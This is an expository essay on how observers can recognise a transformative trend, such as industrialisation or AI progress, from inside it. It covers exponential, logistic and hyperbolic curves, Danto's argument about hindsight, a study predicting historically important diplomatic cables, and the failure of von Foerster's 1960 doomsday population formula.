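# Recognising a transformative trend from inside it, and the inflection-point problem

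## Growth curves, logarithmic plots and the meaning of "turning point"

A transformative trend is a growth process that eventually changes how a whole civilisation lives or produces. The Industrial Revolution is the usual example, and many people now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is another. Historians can describe such a change once it is over, but people living through its early decades have only the early data, which are small, noisy and easy to mistake for ordinary growth. What would someone in 1790, or someone today, have to see to know that such a change had begun?

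For the observer of 1790, the answer depends partly on when the change started, and two recent estimates put the start well before the steam-driven factory. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, arrives at about 1700. He uses a "hard steps" model, in which history passes through a few very improbable transitions, and the date is only as reliable as his assumption that there are six. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to estimates of world population and got 1693. If either estimate is roughly right, the change had been under way for some ninety years by 1790.

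### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic plot

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a given time. At modest rates, a quantity's doubling time in years is about 70 divided by its yearly percentage growth rate. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% a year, which doubles in about 23. Growth at a constant percentage rate is called exponential. Felten points out that it is very common in nature and in society, so growing exponentially does not by itself make a quantity special, and what matters is how fast it grows.

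On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical steps represent equal multiplications, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Something that grows by a constant percentage therefore climbs the same height every year and makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. On an ordinary plot, equal steps represent equal additions, so the slope is the amount gained per year.

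### Four curves

Most arguments about long trends involve one of four curves, which differ in how the gain depends on the size already reached.

In linear growth the gain is the same in every period: N = N₀ + at, where N₀ is the starting value and a the fixed gain. In exponential growth the gain is proportional to the size: N = N₀(1 + g)ᵗ, where g is the growth rate. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts close to exponential and levels off at a ceiling K, because the gain is proportional to the size and to the share of the ceiling still unused. Its formula is N = K / (1 + Abᵗ), where A sets the starting value and b, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed. In hyperbolic growth the gain is proportional to the square of the size, so the growth rate rises as the quantity rises and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Its formula is N = C / (T − t), where C is a constant and T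 is the finite date at which N reaches infinity.

Suppose now that some measure of output stands at 100 and ten years later at 125. All four formulas can pass through both values. With t in decades:

| Decade t | Linear: 100 + 25t | Exponential: 100 × 1.25ᵗ | Logistic: 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.75ᵗ) | Hyperbolic: 500 / (5 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
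| 2 | 150 | 156 | 154 | 167 |
| 3 | 175 | 195 | 186 | 250 |
| 4 | 200 | 244 | 221 | 500 |
| 5 | 225 | 305 | 257 | infinite |
| 10 | 350 | 931 | 408 | no meaning |

After twenty years the exponential and logistic values differ by about two points, so a 2% counting error would hide the difference. After a hundred years the exponential value is more than twice the logistic one. In a comment on Felten's post, Kevin Kenny writes that many natural processes that look exponential are logistic, and that the bend is "well-nigh impossible" to predict until it is close. That seems right for anyone who has only three or four readings and no independent knowledge of the ceiling.

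On an ordinary plot the linear series is a straight line and the other three curve upward at first. The logistic later levels off to form an S, and the hyperbola becomes vertical at the fifth decade. On a logarithmic plot the exponential is straight, while the linear series gradually flattens because a fixed gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total (25% in the first decade, 12.5% in the fifth). The logistic also flattens as it approaches its ceiling. The hyperbola still curves upward, with growth of 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in successive decades. Plotting 1/N makes the hyperbola a straight line, since in the table 1/N starts at 0.010 and falls by 0.002 each decade until it reaches zero. Yakovenko recommends this plot for population and says that he knows of no demographic paper that uses it.

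World population has followed more than one of these curves. Yakovenko's series runs from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to just over 8 billion in 2023. Up to about 3000 BCE it lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. After that it climbs above the line, and from about 1700 to 2000 a hyperbola fits it well. The population record supports Paul Christiano's objection to Felten's claim that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote in the comments that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He added that growth rates cannot go on rising for ever.

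The best-known hyperbolic forecast shows that a curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), their formula gave an infinite population at 2026.87, give or take about five and a half years, and von Foerster picked Friday 13 November 2026, his own birthday, as doomsday. When the day came, the world held about 8.3 billion people. Demographers had objected that doubling times cannot shrink without limit, if only because a pregnancy lasts nine months. Yet the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, calls the formula's agreement with the data extraordinary from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall,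 quoted in the same article, thinks the error was to treat a passing demographic pattern as a timeless law.

Yakovenko's own forecast may also be too low. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The estimate for November 2026 is already higher, although he uses World Bank counts, which run slightly lower than the United Nations figures.

### Two meanings of "inflection point"

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way. Merriam-Webster's *inflection point* lists this sense second, after a looser one, "a moment when significant change occurs or may occur". KMUW's *Inflection Point* (2019), a radio commentary, credits business with broadening the term, which then spread to politics and culture. It is now common in discussions of AI. TechRadar's *Just do it* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in June 2025,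 "We hit a real inflection point for the use of these models." Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia applied the term to AI agents, programs that act on their own, in a headline of February 2026.

In its strict sense, "inflection point" can mean nearly the opposite of what such speakers intend. Of the four curves, only the logistic has a strict inflection point. In the table it falls at 250, half the ceiling, shortly before the end of the fifth decade. The quantity gains more each decade until then and less each decade afterwards, so a boom reaches its strict inflection point when its yearly gains are largest and start to shrink.

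A pure exponential has no strict inflection point. Its gains in the table are 25, 31, 39, 49 and 61, each a quarter larger than the last, so on an ordinary plot the curve always bends upward. The second derivative of N₀eʳᵗ is r² times N, which is positive wherever N is positive and so never changes sign. On a logarithmic plot the curve is a straight line. An exponential also has no "knee" where it suddenly turns steep, a point the blogger amitp (2005) made in complaining about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of that word.

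People who use "inflection point" loosely usually mean a lasting change in the growth rate, for which "turning point" is a clearer name. If a quantity grows at 1% a year until some date and at 3% a year afterwards, an ordinary plot bends upward both before and after that date. There is therefore no strict inflection point there, although this is the kind of change people often call one. On a logarithmic plot, the same growth appears as two straight lines that meet at an angle.

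Strict inflection points are hard to place even when someone is looking for them. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza predicted in 1996 that the yearly increase in world population would peak around 2007. As Yakovenko tells it, Kapitza later moved the date to 2000, by which time the increase had already peaked and begun to fall.

### The inflection-point problem

The inflection-point problem, which takes its name from the loose sense of the term, is that a turning point leaves almost no trace in the data at the time it happens. If the quantity above is at 100 on the day its growth rate triples from 1% to 3%, a year later it is at 103, where the old rate would have given 101. A bad harvest, a war or a careless count could easily produce a two-point gap. The rate doesn't change again, but the gap widens to 116 against 105 after five years, 197 against 126 after 23 years, and 792 against 201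 after 70 years.

A turning point must also last. If growth rises to 3% for three years and then returns to 1%, the first three readings are the same as they would be in a lasting rise. To tell the two cases apart early, an observer needs some other kind of knowledge, such as an understanding of what is causing the growth.

Yakovenko's two population curves cross in 1693, where the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. His formulas put the growth rate at about 0.09% a year just before the crossing and 0.39% just after. At the higher rate, a population of 580 million grows by about 23 million over the next ten years, compared with 5 million under the older trend. Nobody was counting the world's population in 1703, and the error in any estimate would have been larger than this 3% difference. The date also needs some care, because two smooth curves drawn through later reconstructions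 will cross in a particular year whether or not anything sudden happened then.

Whether a person could notice the growth depends on how much of it happened within a lifetime. In the early exponential period, someone who lived sixty years saw world population rise by about 2%, and Yakovenko concludes that individuals then hardly noticed systematic change. By his later formula, someone born in 1730 had lived through a rise of about a third by 1790, which was large enough to notice for anyone with the means to measure it.

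### Three things an observer might recognise

A person who says that a great change has begun may be claiming that a trend exists, that it has changed speed, or that it will transform society. These claims need different evidence. The first requires enough readings to rule out chance. The second requires readings from before the turning point and enough from after it. The third requires an argument about how the quantity will affect people's lives once it is large, which a growth curve cannot provide.

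In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. By the rule of thumb that Princeton CITP cites as Moore's Law, the speed and capacity of computers doubled every 18 months for roughly fifty years, increasing about ten-billion-fold. This trend had an enormous effect on society but no turning point. A savings account whose interest rate rises from 1% to 3% has a turning point but no such effect. Von Foerster and his co-authors recognised a real trend and its unusual shape, but were wrong about where it led.

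Public statements about AI tend to blur the distinction between the three. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman, at Amazon Web Services' re:Invent conference in late 2026, spoke of how much progress had "accelerated this year", expected it to accelerate again, and said that by the end of 2027 expectations of AI would have "totally changed". He was combining a change of speed with a transformation, and as reported he did not say which quantity had sped up. He was also speaking as the seller of the product. In the interview of June 2025 he had claimed an inflection point in the *use* of AI models, but also that the *rate of progress* of the previous five years should continue for at least five more. These claims are compatible because use and progress are different quantities with different curves, but a listener who missed the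 distinction could mistake a forecast of progress at a steady rate for a claim that progress had reached a turning point.

There are roughly four views on how much an observer can know about a turning point. The first is that people can identify one only in hindsight, because it depends on what happens afterwards. The second is that observers can predict the change by extrapolating a steady growth rate to the date when the quantity becomes large enough to matter, without having to detect a change in the rate. The third is that the turning point is an illusion, because wherever an observer is on an exponential curve, the steep part seems to have just begun. The fourth is that the signs do appear in time, but people misread them or wait for one another to act.

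## The view that only hindsight can identify a turning point

In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel wrote that "the owl of Minerva spreads its wings only with the falling of the dusk". Minerva was the Roman goddess of wisdom. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) quote the line in *Predicting history* and take it to mean that philosophers can understand an era only as it is ending. But Hegel's remark is an image, and someone could accept it and still think a very well-informed contemporary would do better. In the 1960s the American philosopher Arthur Danto tried to rule that out.

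### Danto's argument

Danto started from sentences that historians write, such as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". This sentence describes an event of 1618, but it is true only because the war went on until 1648. Danto called it a narrative sentence, meaning one that refers to at least two events at different times and describes only the earlier. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, contrasts it with "the war begins", which a witness in 1618 could have confirmed at the time. Similarly, a witness who sees Jones planting a rose cannot see that he is planting a prize-winning rose, because the competition has not taken place yet. Roth (2012), in *The Pasts*, concludes that the list of true statements about a moment keeps growing after it has passed. For example, no one could truthfully say until after 1543 that Aristarchus had anticipated Copernicus in 270 BC.

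Danto imagined an ideal chronicler to show that the difficulty has nothing to do with poor information. This person knows everything as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. The chronicler's entry for 1618 would describe perfectly how Protestant nobles threw the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague, which set off the Thirty Years War. But the entry would not mention a war by that name, and the chronicler could not have learned the name from any further research into the state of the world in 1618.

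Applied to turning points, the argument runs as follows:

1. To call a year a turning point is to claim that the growth rate changed then and stayed changed, so the claim refers to later years.
2. A claim about later years is true only if those years turn out as claimed.
3. However much people know about the present, they do not know how later years will turn out.

Danto's argument implies that nobody can know, in the year itself, that it is a turning point, but it is compatible with having good reason to expect that the year will prove to be one. Van den Akker's example is Danto's own book, *Analytical Philosophy of History*. When it came out in 1965, there was plausibly some evidence that it would become a classic, although this was different from the evidence readers had by 1985, when it was reissued.

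The third premise is the most open to dispute. Danto had two arguments for it, and Haddock (2008), in *Danto's Dialectic*, finds both weaker than Danto supposed. One is that statements about the future are not yet true, and nobody can know what isn't true. Haddock replies that Danto simply assumes that such statements are not yet true. On a rival view, someone who predicted in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands said something true, even though the invasion was more than a year away.

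Danto's other argument is that people who hear a prediction can often make it false, and a belief that somebody could easily make false is not knowledge, even if it happens to come true. Haddock accepts a version of this, but only for events within somebody's power. He concludes that there are limits to what anyone can know about the future, a much weaker conclusion than Danto wanted. These limits are probably looser for trends than for decisions, because a minister can cancel an order in an afternoon, but hardly anyone can quickly reverse the growth of a whole economy.

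*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophical paper, accepts the case of the ideal chronicler but denies that it applies only to history. It borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which an animal population splits in two and biologists cannot tell until many generations later whether a new species had begun to form. The paper distinguishes this from failing to notice evidence that is already available. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the scored rock and stranded boulders that glaciers had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that the signs of glaciers were as clear as the signs of fire in a burnt-down house.

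The two men in Wales had all the evidence they needed but lacked the idea that would have made sense of it. Dennett's biologists would have to wait even with a better theory, because the facts that will decide whether there is a new species do not exist yet. People living through an economic transformation may have both problems. The classical economists, who wrote during the Industrial Revolution, are an obvious case to examine.

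### A test on two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument concerns certainty, so it leaves open how often contemporaries guess right. Risi and colleagues wanted to measure this. The ideal data would be a complete list of events, each rated at the time and again by historians decades later. No such list exists, so they used diplomatic cables instead.

The collection holds 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad. It runs from 1973, when the department began storing cables electronically, to 1979, the last year then open to researchers. Most deal with routine matters such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of the cables, about one in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy.

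The researchers also scored each cable by how important it had seemed to its author. Two historians familiar with the period read hundreds of cables and identified 22 labels that reflected perceived importance. Each label had a weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its labels' weights. A high secrecy classification raised the score, as did "eyes only" or "Cherokee", a code word for messages meant for the president or the secretary of state. Labels that marked a cable as administrative lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of weights was subjective.

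To turn scores into predictions, they set a cutoff and flagged every cable above it as one that historians would select. They judged the predictions by precision, the share of flagged cables that historians did select, and recall, the share of selected cables that the method had flagged. Lowering the cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision. Flagging every cable would give perfect recall but would not distinguish the cables historians selected from the rest.

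The F1 score combines the two measures as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. With precision of 1% and recall of 100%, the ordinary average of the two is about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

The best F1 was 0.86 in a balanced sample, which had one unselected cable for each selected one. It fell to 0.33 with 50 unselected cables for each selected one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 in the full collection. The diplomats' labels were the same throughout, but the important cables had to be found among more unimportant ones.

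### Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of historic events and mistakes 10% of ordinary events for historic ones. Given 1,000 of each, the judge raises 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so precision is 90%. If the same judge is given 1,000 historic events and 1,132,000 ordinary ones, the proportion in the full set of cables, there are still 900 correct alarms but 113,200 false ones, and precision falls below 1%.

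The judge is as good as before at telling historic events from ordinary ones. But for half of the events he flags to be historic, he could mistake no more than about one ordinary event in 1,260 for a historic one. He could be stricter, but then he would miss more historic events. This is why F1 fell so far even though Risi and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each sample.

The odds that a flagged event is historic equal the odds before it was flagged, multiplied by the rate of correct detection and divided by the rate of false alarms. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 1,132. The judge is nine times as likely to flag a historic event as an ordinary one, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 126.

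The same arithmetic applies to public claims that something is historic. In a simple web search, Risi and colleagues found more than 100 uses of the phrase "historic moment" a month. If few of those moments will matter to later historians, most of the claims are wrong, even if the people making them are fairly perceptive. Anyone who watches hundreds of data series for a change of speed faces a similar problem with false alarms.

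### A machine in place of the ideal chronicler

The diplomats' labels may have been a poor guide, and someone who used all the information in the cables might have done better. To test this, Risi and colleagues built a machine-learning model as a rough stand-in for Danto's chronicler. Its inputs were the text of the cables, sorted into 500 topics, and thousands of other features. They trained it on the historians' selections for 1973 to 1978 and tested it on the 321,654 cables of 1979, of which historians had selected 168.

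| Cables of 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged (true positives) | 17 | 27 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 753 | 173 |
| Selected by historians but missed | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The model's F1 was about four times that of the labels, mainly because it raised 580 fewer false alarms. It found only ten more of the selected cables, and the two methods had only three correct finds in common. The labels wrongly flagged fewer than one in 400 ordinary cables, but 98% of the cables they flagged were ordinary.

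One cable the model missed concerned a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked administrative, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any selected cable. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. This is close to what Danto had in mind, since much of the cable's importance came from a social change that was then still under way.

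Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", although they hold that historical importance is partly predictable. They estimate that a model tuned for recall might find more than 80% of the selected cables if its users accepted many more false alarms. This might suit an archivist with time to read the extra cables.

### How much the test proves

The diplomats did much better at the top of the scale. Of the ten cables with the highest scores, eight concerned the most important events of the period, among them the Iranian Revolution, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. These extreme cases are more relevant to civilisation-scale change than the average cable. Still, ten cables are very few, and the historians who set the weights already knew how the 1970s had turned out, which could have influenced their choices. *Predicting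 the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one had guessed correctly all along.

The labels are also an imperfect measure of what diplomats thought would matter to history. Nearly all of the highest-scored false alarms were classified secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Diplomats restrict such cables so that colleagues will handle them carefully at the time, not to predict what a historian will choose thirty years later. The 753 false alarms therefore probably exaggerate how badly contemporaries judged.

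The answer key is also imperfect, because the official historians may not have examined all 1.95 million cables and had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation. When Risi and colleagues checked the model's 173 false alarms by hand, 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct finds. Counting these as correct would raise its F1 to 0.24, which is still low. Different historians might also have chosen different cables, and Gill and colleagues note that historians rarely test their own judgement explicitly.

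The disagreement has limits. First Things' *Changing past and realism* quotes the philosopher David Weberman, who argues that historians' interests determine which of an event's consequences they write about, but not whether the event had them. The choice of 1,723 cables reflects one institution's view of American foreign policy, whereas whether output grew at 1% or 3% over a decade depends much less on anybody's interests, even if statisticians argue about how to measure growth.

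### From events to trends

An event happens once, and its importance may depend on a long chain of accidents. Risi and colleagues write that a chronicler on 14 July 1789 could have foreseen what the storming of the Bastille would mean only by predicting both the French Revolution and the change it made in ideas of sovereignty. A trend, by contrast, produces a new measurement every year, and each one tests the claim that growth has changed speed.

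Haddock points out that only the chronicle's latest entries lack a known future. By 1648 the chronicler has recorded both the beginning and the end of the war, and a historian can connect them. Hindsight about a growth rate also builds up gradually. When growth rises from 1% to 3% a year, the chronicler can record the first year's gain but cannot know whether the new rate will last. After 23 years, the statement that growth has run at 3% throughout refers only to the past.

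Danto also allowed his chronicler to describe things in progress. "Jones is planting a rose" can be true even if no rose ever grows, and Haddock adds that a tree can be falling to the ground even if someone then catches it. In the same way, someone living at the time could have known that factories were replacing hand weavers without knowing how far the change would go.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on which claim about a trend it is used against. It does not affect the claim that a trend exists, because the measurements have already been made. In the first year, it is decisive against the claim that growth has permanently changed speed. It weakens as the new rate persists, although growth could still return to the old rate later. It applies fully to the claim that a trend will transform society, because that claim is about a society that does not exist yet. Even then, it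 rules out only certainty. Judging by the cables, confident early claims should be heavily discounted when few of the candidates turn out to matter.

If the turning point came around 1700, Danto's argument does not rule out an observer recognising the faster growth in 1790, but the lack of reliable population counts might well have prevented it.

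## The view that the trend line shows the change in advance

Even if Danto's argument is correct, people can have good reasons to expect a great change, and those who extrapolate trends think a steady growth rate is one. If the method works, an observer can predict the date of the transformation decades ahead, while the growing quantity is still too small for most people to notice.

### Kurzweil's two views of the future

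Kurzweil (2005) makes the fullest popular case for the method in *The Singularity Is Near*. He contrasts the "intuitive linear" view, on which the next decade will bring roughly as much change as the last, with the "historical exponential" view, on which each decade brings more change than the one before by a constant factor. He thinks almost everyone, including experts, forecasts linearly because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

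He illustrates the mistake with a lake whose owner worries that lily pads will cover it and kill his fish. The pads double every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the water, the owner judges it safe to go on holiday. A few weeks later they cover all of it, since seven doublings multiply the area by 128. The doubling time stayed the same throughout, so if the owner had known it, he could have worked out before he left when the pads would cover the lake.

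The human genome is a real example. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. But if the yearly output doubles every year, the total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 times the first year's work, which passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year. In 2003 the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished. Kurzweil makes the same point about the internet, which had tens of thousands of nodes in the mid-1980s. The number was doubling every year, or growing about a thousandfold every ten years, so tens of millions were likely within a decade.

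These examples make the method look more reliable than it is, because Kurzweil chose them after the trends had continued. A fair test would include trends that stopped. The speed of passenger aircraft, for instance, rose for half a century and has not risen since Concorde entered service in 1976.

Kurzweil also makes a bolder claim, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured in years of progress at the rate of 2000, he puts the twentieth century at about 20 years and the twenty-first at about 20,000. The larger number matches a sum that applies the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 14,800. The unit is a bigger problem than this discrepancy, because years of progress can't be counted and checked for doubling the way network nodes or letters of DNA can.

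Kurzweil's record is also weaker on the consequences of measured trends. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, guessed that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that they would take five to ten years, because researchers had already produced the effect in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug was on sale by 2013. He also expected devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, and these do not exist either. His most famous predictions are human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026), and those dates have not arrived yet.

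Kurzweil also warned against the opposite error of expecting exponential growth to bring every change at once. He writes that investors bid up internet shares between 1997 and 2000 far beyond what even exponential growth could justify, while internet use rose smoothly through both the boom and the crash.

### One smooth curve

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He opens by claiming that "the takeoff has started". He writes that technological progress is one exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asks readers to consider how a forecast of 2025's AI would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with how ordinary the five years felt. He argues that daily life feels normal, with no moment of rupture, because people quickly come to take each new ability for granted.

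Altman also gives reasons for the curve to continue. AI tools help researchers build better AI, profits pay for more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots. These loops would speed up progress, so his essay contains both a steady trend and a prediction of acceleration. He forecast that systems would produce new insights in 2026 and that robots would do real-world tasks in 2027. By July 2026 he was telling a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. "Singularity" is a metaphor here. In mathematics it means a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, and Kurzweil accepts that real growth rates will stay finite, however large.

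Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. He had earlier worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he was answering claims that AI progress had stalled, and he compared them with the early reaction to Covid-19, when politicians and journalists went on treating a pandemic as unlikely long after anyone could have worked out its timing and scale from the case numbers. Schrittwieser extended the trend in AI time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, and projected that they would reach a full working day by mid-2026. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, which measures these horizons, admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that progress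 had exceeded their own forecast.

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of course notes, distinguishes forecasts that assume no change from forecasts that assume the present trend will continue. In February 2020, most people would have agreed that Covid case numbers were going to rise, but they still expected the world at the end of March to look much as it did in mid-February. They had not thought about what effects the higher case numbers would have.

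### The inference and its assumption

Kurzweil, Altman and Schrittwieser share an argument with this form:

1. A quantity has grown at a roughly steady rate for years.
2. It will go on growing at that rate until it reaches a certain level.
3. At that level it will change how people live.
4. The change will therefore come when the trend line reaches that level.

If the quantity now stands at Q, the level that matters is L, and the doubling time is D, the wait is

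D × log₂(L / Q).

A quantity that doubles every year takes about ten years to grow a thousandfold. If the required level is really four times higher than the forecaster thought, reaching it takes only two more years. This is a considerable strength of the method, because people can disagree widely about how capable a machine must be to transform the economy and still expect the change at about the same time.

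The method is much more sensitive to the growth rate. If the doubling time lengthens to two years, the wait becomes twenty years instead of ten. If growth stops after five doublings, the quantity levels off at 32 times today's value, far below the required level. The crucial assumption is therefore the second premise, that whatever has been causing the growth will keep working until the quantity is large enough. Measurements cannot prove this, for the reason Danto gave: they cover only the past.

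For an epidemic, the assumption has independent support, because epidemiologists know why cases multiply and that growth must slow once most people have had the disease or changed their behaviour. This let them judge how far they could safely extend the curve of early 2020. World population is a harder test, because in 1960 researchers had a very long trend, a plausible cause and a formula that kept fitting the data for decades.

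### The population equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and looked for a rule connecting them.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve, and the assumption works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. The three engineers argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions, so that a larger population is better at overcoming natural obstacles and grows faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population N, as a₀N^(1/k), and estimated the constants from the data. The result was

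N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The exponent k came out at 0.990, give or take 0.009, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%.

The growth rate follows from taking logarithms:

ln N = ln(1.79 × 10¹¹) − 0.99 ln(2026.87 − t).

Differentiating with respect to t gives

growth rate = 0.99 / (2026.87 − t).

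The growth rate is thus roughly one divided by the number of years left. It comes to 1.5% in mid-1960, 2.1% in mid-1980 and 3.8% in mid-2000. If growth had kept to this pattern, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The 1960 paper calculated that Charlemagne, with the formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own margin at about ten years and noted that it was extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. But it measured Charlemagne's accuracy against a date that came from the formula itself. The 4% figure is also misleading, because the formula gives just under five doublings between the year 0 and 1958, and more than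 seven between 1958 and the middle of 2026. Most of the growth on the curve was therefore in the period for which the paper had no data.

The following table compares the formula's values with the United Nations' mid-year estimates, in billions of people. Each growth rate is the continuously compounded average since the previous row.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Actual total against formula | Growth per year, formula | Growth per year, actual |
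|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | +7% | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | +12% | 1.62% | 2.03% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | +11% | 1.93% | 1.85% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | +4% | 2.40% | 1.81% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | −12% | 3.18% | 1.47% |
| 2010 | 11.24 | 7.02 | −38% | 4.72% | 1.29% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | −98% | 23.4% | 1.05% |

Von Foerster's formula was a good thirty-year forecast. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern as saying that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. The Hudson Institute has claimed more generally that journalists using simple extrapolations have often forecast better than highly skilled scientists and engineers.

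Someone in 1960 could also have tried simpler curves. On today's estimates, population grew from 2.49 billion in 1950 to 3.02 billion in 1960. Adding the same number of people every decade gives 4.6 billion for 1990, 14% too low. Repeating the same percentage growth gives 5.3 billion, which is almost exactly right and better than the hyperbola. Kurzweil's advice to think exponentially would have worked well over those thirty years. By 2026, however, the "intuitive linear" forecast he warns against is slightly closer, at 22% too low, than the exponential one, at 27% too high.

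### How the total hid the slowdown

World population growth peaked in 1963 at about 2.3% a year, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). This was only three years after the paper appeared, yet the actual population stayed above the curve for another thirty years.

Total population reflects all earlier growth, so it responds slowly when growth slows. In the 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted and built up a lead of about 12%. Around the mid-1970s actual growth fell below the formula's rate, which by then had risen to about 1.9%, but the lead did not disappear until about the end of 1993. The original fit was typically off by about 7%, and the total did not fall further below the curve than that until about 1998. An observer who checked only the total would have noticed nothing clearly wrong until 35 years after growth began to slow.

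Observers did check the total. An online bibliography by the management scholar Stuart Umpleby lists a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and another from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The 1987 title was correct, since population was then about 7% above the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Small differences between population estimates can move the date when population fell below the curve by a year or so.

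Some demographers recognised the slowdown much earlier because they were watching births. In 1967 Donald Bogue argued in *The End of the Population Explosion* that the spread of birth control would bring growth down every year from 1965 onwards. In 1978 he and Amy Ong Tsui reported in *Declining World Fertility* that women around the world were having fewer children than a decade before. Bogue was right about the direction about 25 years before the total fell below the curve, but he badly overestimated the speed. He expected growth to be close to zero by about 2000, when it was still well above 1%.

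Bogue knew the cause, so he could tell that the trend would bend. The formula did not account for contraception, but it gave better totals for the next two decades. Someone who needed both the direction and the numbers could not have relied on either alone. The demographer Peter McDonald, quoted in IBTimes UK, thinks fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

### What people wrote when the date arrived

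When 13 November 2026 came, commentators disagreed about when the formula had failed. According to UA.News, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed to the peak in the growth rate in the early 1960s. The economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News that the figures had made sense until around the 1980s. MacEachern chose 1993, and an earlier blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dated the escape from doomsday to around 2000. These dates are compatible if the growth rate is considered separately from the total population. The growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, and by 2000 the total was visibly off the curve.

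In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Cohen points out that the formula's margin of error of five and a half years rules out naming an exact day. Even with doomsday moved to the latest date in that range, in 2032, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 31 billion people for mid-2026, almost four times the real number. The margin covers only uncertainty in the constants, assuming that population follows a hyperbola, and doesn't allow for population ceasing to follow one, as it did.

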